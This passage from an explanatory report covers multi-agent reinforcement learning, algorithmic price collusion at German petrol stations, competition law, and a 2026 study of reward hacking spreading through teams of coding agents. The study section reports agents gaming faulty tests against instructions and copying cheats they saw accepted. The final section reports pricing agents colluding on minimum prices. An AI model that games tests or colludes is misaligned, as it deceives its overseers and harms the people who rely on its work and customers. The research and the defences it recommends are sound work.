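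An owner who controls all ten agents can also change their rewards without changing what the store returns. If every agent's reward is the group's total payoff, contributing increases an agent's reward at any R above 0.1. Learning this takes about 4(n − 1) rounds, which is 36 with ten agents and almost 400 with a hundred.

A difference reward, an approach associated with David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, removes the noise by giving each agent the group's total minus what the total would have been without its contribution. In the data store this is nR − 1 per unit contributed, whatever the others do. Someone who knows R has to calculate it. Separate owners would also have to agree to train their agents on a reward that differs from what the agents earn for them.

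### Social preferences without access to others' rewards

Adding other agents' rewards to an agent's own usually requires access to those rewards, which separate owners may not share. In October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues tested a method that doesn't need them. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies that model to what another agent sees and does to estimate how well it would have done in the other's place. It uses the estimate in an ordinary social preference, such as benevolence or dislike of inequality, so it is not selfish even though it is uncoupled.

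In Clean Up, the river-cleaning game described earlier, groups of five agents did far better with this method than when each agent was trained only on its own reward.

| Training signal | Apples per episode, whole group | Apples for the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolence, others' true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolence, estimated rewards | 1,286 | 83 |
| Dislike of inequality, others' true rewards | 964 | 96 |
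| Dislike of inequality, estimated rewards | 1,353 | 252 |

The most productive group divided the work least evenly. Its two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest got nothing to eat. An operator who tracks only total upkeep of the data store could miss the same kind of inequality.

The version with estimated rewards and dislike of inequality shared both apples and cleaning almost equally. It also included an estimate of what other agents were about to earn. Without this estimate, an agent that is cleaning looks poor even though apples will soon grow for it, so agents that dislike being ahead stop eating.

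These preferences can fail badly. In Commons Harvest, agents can fire a beam that takes 50 points from the target. Agents that disliked inequality and saw others' true rewards averaged a group total of −1,935, compared with 211 for self-interested agents. Benevolent agents using estimates of others' rewards reached 416, but their poorest member got 8.5 apples, down from 28. When agents could see only the area around them, dislike of inequality stopped working in Clean Up, but benevolence still worked.

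The method also assumes that agents can observe what others see and do during training. Agents sharing a data store might meet this condition because they all use the same payoff formula and the operator could give them each other's logs. But a newcomer without this training could still exploit any agent trained to give weight to the others' payoffs.

### Better feedback among contributors and among sellers

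Agents learn to free-ride faster when they are shown what the other action would have earned, so the operator of the high-return store has good reason to withhold that feedback.

The effect is the same among sellers, but different people benefit. A seller that keeps its price high contributes to joint profit, while one that undercuts free-rides on the other's high price. Customers pay more when sellers cooperate, so they benefit from feedback that ends the cooperation and restores competition.

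This remedy works on memoryless learners for which undercutting is the dominant strategy. A seller that remembers its rival's prices can learn that if it cuts its price today, its rival will match the cut tomorrow. Accurate information about today's profit doesn't remove that reason to keep its price up. Information about rivals can even make the problem worse. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) reports that competition authorities think transparent markets and frequent interaction make collusion easier to reach and sustain.

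In *AI and collusion* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cites research by Keppo and colleagues which found that more agents, and more varied ones, reduce the risk of collusion among sellers. Smaller groups of similar agents would therefore be a poor choice in a market.

### Prices at German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a public database. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied prices from 2016 to 2018. They could not observe which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two such changes occurred within four weeks.

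Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, so Assad and colleagues used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether each station would. Adoption raised margins by about 9% on average, but had no significant effect at stations with no competitor in their postal code. In areas with two stations, margins rose by 38% if both adopted and did not change if only one did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted.

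Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, summarise a later version in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Using four signs of adoption instead of three, they put the average increase at about 15%. In the published version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that margins in areas with two or three stations rose only if all the stations adopted algorithmic pricing.

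The delay suggests that the algorithms learned to keep prices high. After both stations adopted them, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This is closer to the strategies of Q-learners with memory than to spontaneous coupling. The algorithms can see rivals' prices, so they are not completely uncoupled.

The study doesn't establish that the stations chose their software independently. Clark and Ershov point out that nobody outside the firms knows whether competing stations used the same program, and a shared program could coordinate prices without any learning. A brand might also change its pricing policy in other ways when it introduces the software. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the petrol stations as a case study of collusion and links it to selection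 pressures. That link is plausible, since owners are likely to keep software that raises their margins.

A recent German reform illustrates how a rule meant to help customers can have the opposite effect. Since 1 April 2026, petrol stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. The aim, according to the German Federal Government's *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations*, is reliability and transparency for drivers. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) estimates that margins on petrol then rose by 5 to 6 cents per litre, with no significant effect on diesel. One possible reason is that all stations now raise prices at the same moment, so none has to go first and hope that the others follow. The reform came during an energy crisis, which makes its effect harder to isolate.

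### How competition law treats learned cooperation

Competition law mostly prohibits agreements, and independent learners can reach high prices without an agreement. According to the OECD, parallel behaviour without agreement or contact between competitors is generally not an infringement. An infringement of EU law requires some form of communication and mutual commitment, and companies may adapt to what they expect competitors to do. Several countries have not settled whether a firm is accountable for what its algorithm learns.

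The law is clear when people agree first. In 2016 the CMA found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other and had used pricing software to do so. Sharing confidential data through a common supplier can also be illegal. In March 2026 the CMA opened an investigation into Hilton, IHG and Marriott. According to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*, it concerns suspected exchanges of sensitive information through a tool run by the data company CoStar.

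When learners coordinate without contact, the CMA could instead use a market investigation. It says this may allow it to remedy coordination without establishing whether the firms reached a common understanding. A market investigation suits the petrol-station evidence better than a cartel case because it addresses how the market works and doesn't depend on proving intent.

California has gone further on shared software. Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains that AB 325, in force since January 2026, makes it illegal to use or distribute certain pricing algorithms as part of an agreement to restrain trade. The law covers algorithms that have at least two users and rely on competitor data. Cooley's *Navigating Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Software* (2026) adds that New York and other states have banned some pricing algorithms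 in real estate and introduced disclosure requirements.

Independent learners largely fall outside the Californian rule. The official analysis of the bill, quoted in Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, states that businesses using their own proprietary pricing tools "remain unaffected". But the law also makes it easier for a case to reach the stage where a court can order firms to hand over evidence. Perkins Coie's *Algorithmic Price Fixing* reads this as an attempt to help plaintiffs who suspect tacit collusion. Internal records could then show whether a firm knew what its algorithm had learned.

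### Agents that see each other's work

Agents that work in teams often see much more than pricing algorithms, which see their rivals' prices. They may also see what others did and whether it succeeded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines what happens when one member of such a team cheats.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. Vaid instructed the agents not to work around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent therefore had to accept a failed submission, but an agent could cheat by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected. This resembles free-riding, since reliable tests benefit everyone who uses the code, but R can't be calculated because Vaid didn't measure how much cheating harmed others.

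In the main experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled accepted or rejected. The labels gave them information about other agents' payoffs, so they were not uncoupled. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat in the record was often enough to lead others to cheat, and for GPT-4.1 it raised the rate of cheating from 9% to 86%.

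Many agents still cheated when the outcomes were hidden. When Vaid removed both the labels and the explanation of how acceptance worked, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. The record apparently showed agents how to cheat, as well as suggesting that cheating was allowed.

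Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbours. Starting from one planted cheater, cheating rose to 30% within three rounds of its first appearance when honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12% when they posted warnings. The timing of warnings mattered in teams, where 20% cheated after a warning about a cheat the record had not labelled, compared with 82% when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.

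The habit of cheating did not always last. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap shrank, with rates of 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

Models also differed in how they responded to cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites work by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so an operator shouldn't assume that a model's good record in one setting will hold in another.

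### What researchers and regulators recommend

Vaid recommends that developers test models when they can see other agents' graded work, since agents that seldom cheat alone may cheat in a team. A system should mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and warnings should reach the team before work is accepted. Honest agents may also need a way to reverse an acceptance. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. For the data store, the equivalent would be to verify upkeep before crediting it and to keep a free-rider's higher earnings off any shared scoreboard.

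The CMA advises firms to keep competitors' confidential information out of their pricing and to take care when using the same algorithm as a rival. Firms that use language models may also need to test how prompt wording affects prices and to include explicit instructions against collusion. A later OECD analysis suggests that authorities may have to examine design choices and oversight instead of relying on evidence of intent. This fits what is known about learning rules, because a developer can unintentionally produce cooperation by choosing a particular exploration rate.

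Clark and Ershov propose that authorities test algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that respond to a rival's price cut with a punishment designed to keep prices high. Such a test could detect the behaviour seen at German petrol stations. It would miss two memoryless Q-learners that keep prices high through coupling, because neither has a punishment strategy. A better test would also run copies of the algorithm against each other for a long time, then give them feedback about the prices they did not charge and check whether prices fall.

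Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on shared protocols, which could prevent failures like the flooded job queue. But in its pricing experiments, agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. An operator who wants ten agents to maintain a data store should let them talk, but closing the private channel between sellers is not enough to make them compete.
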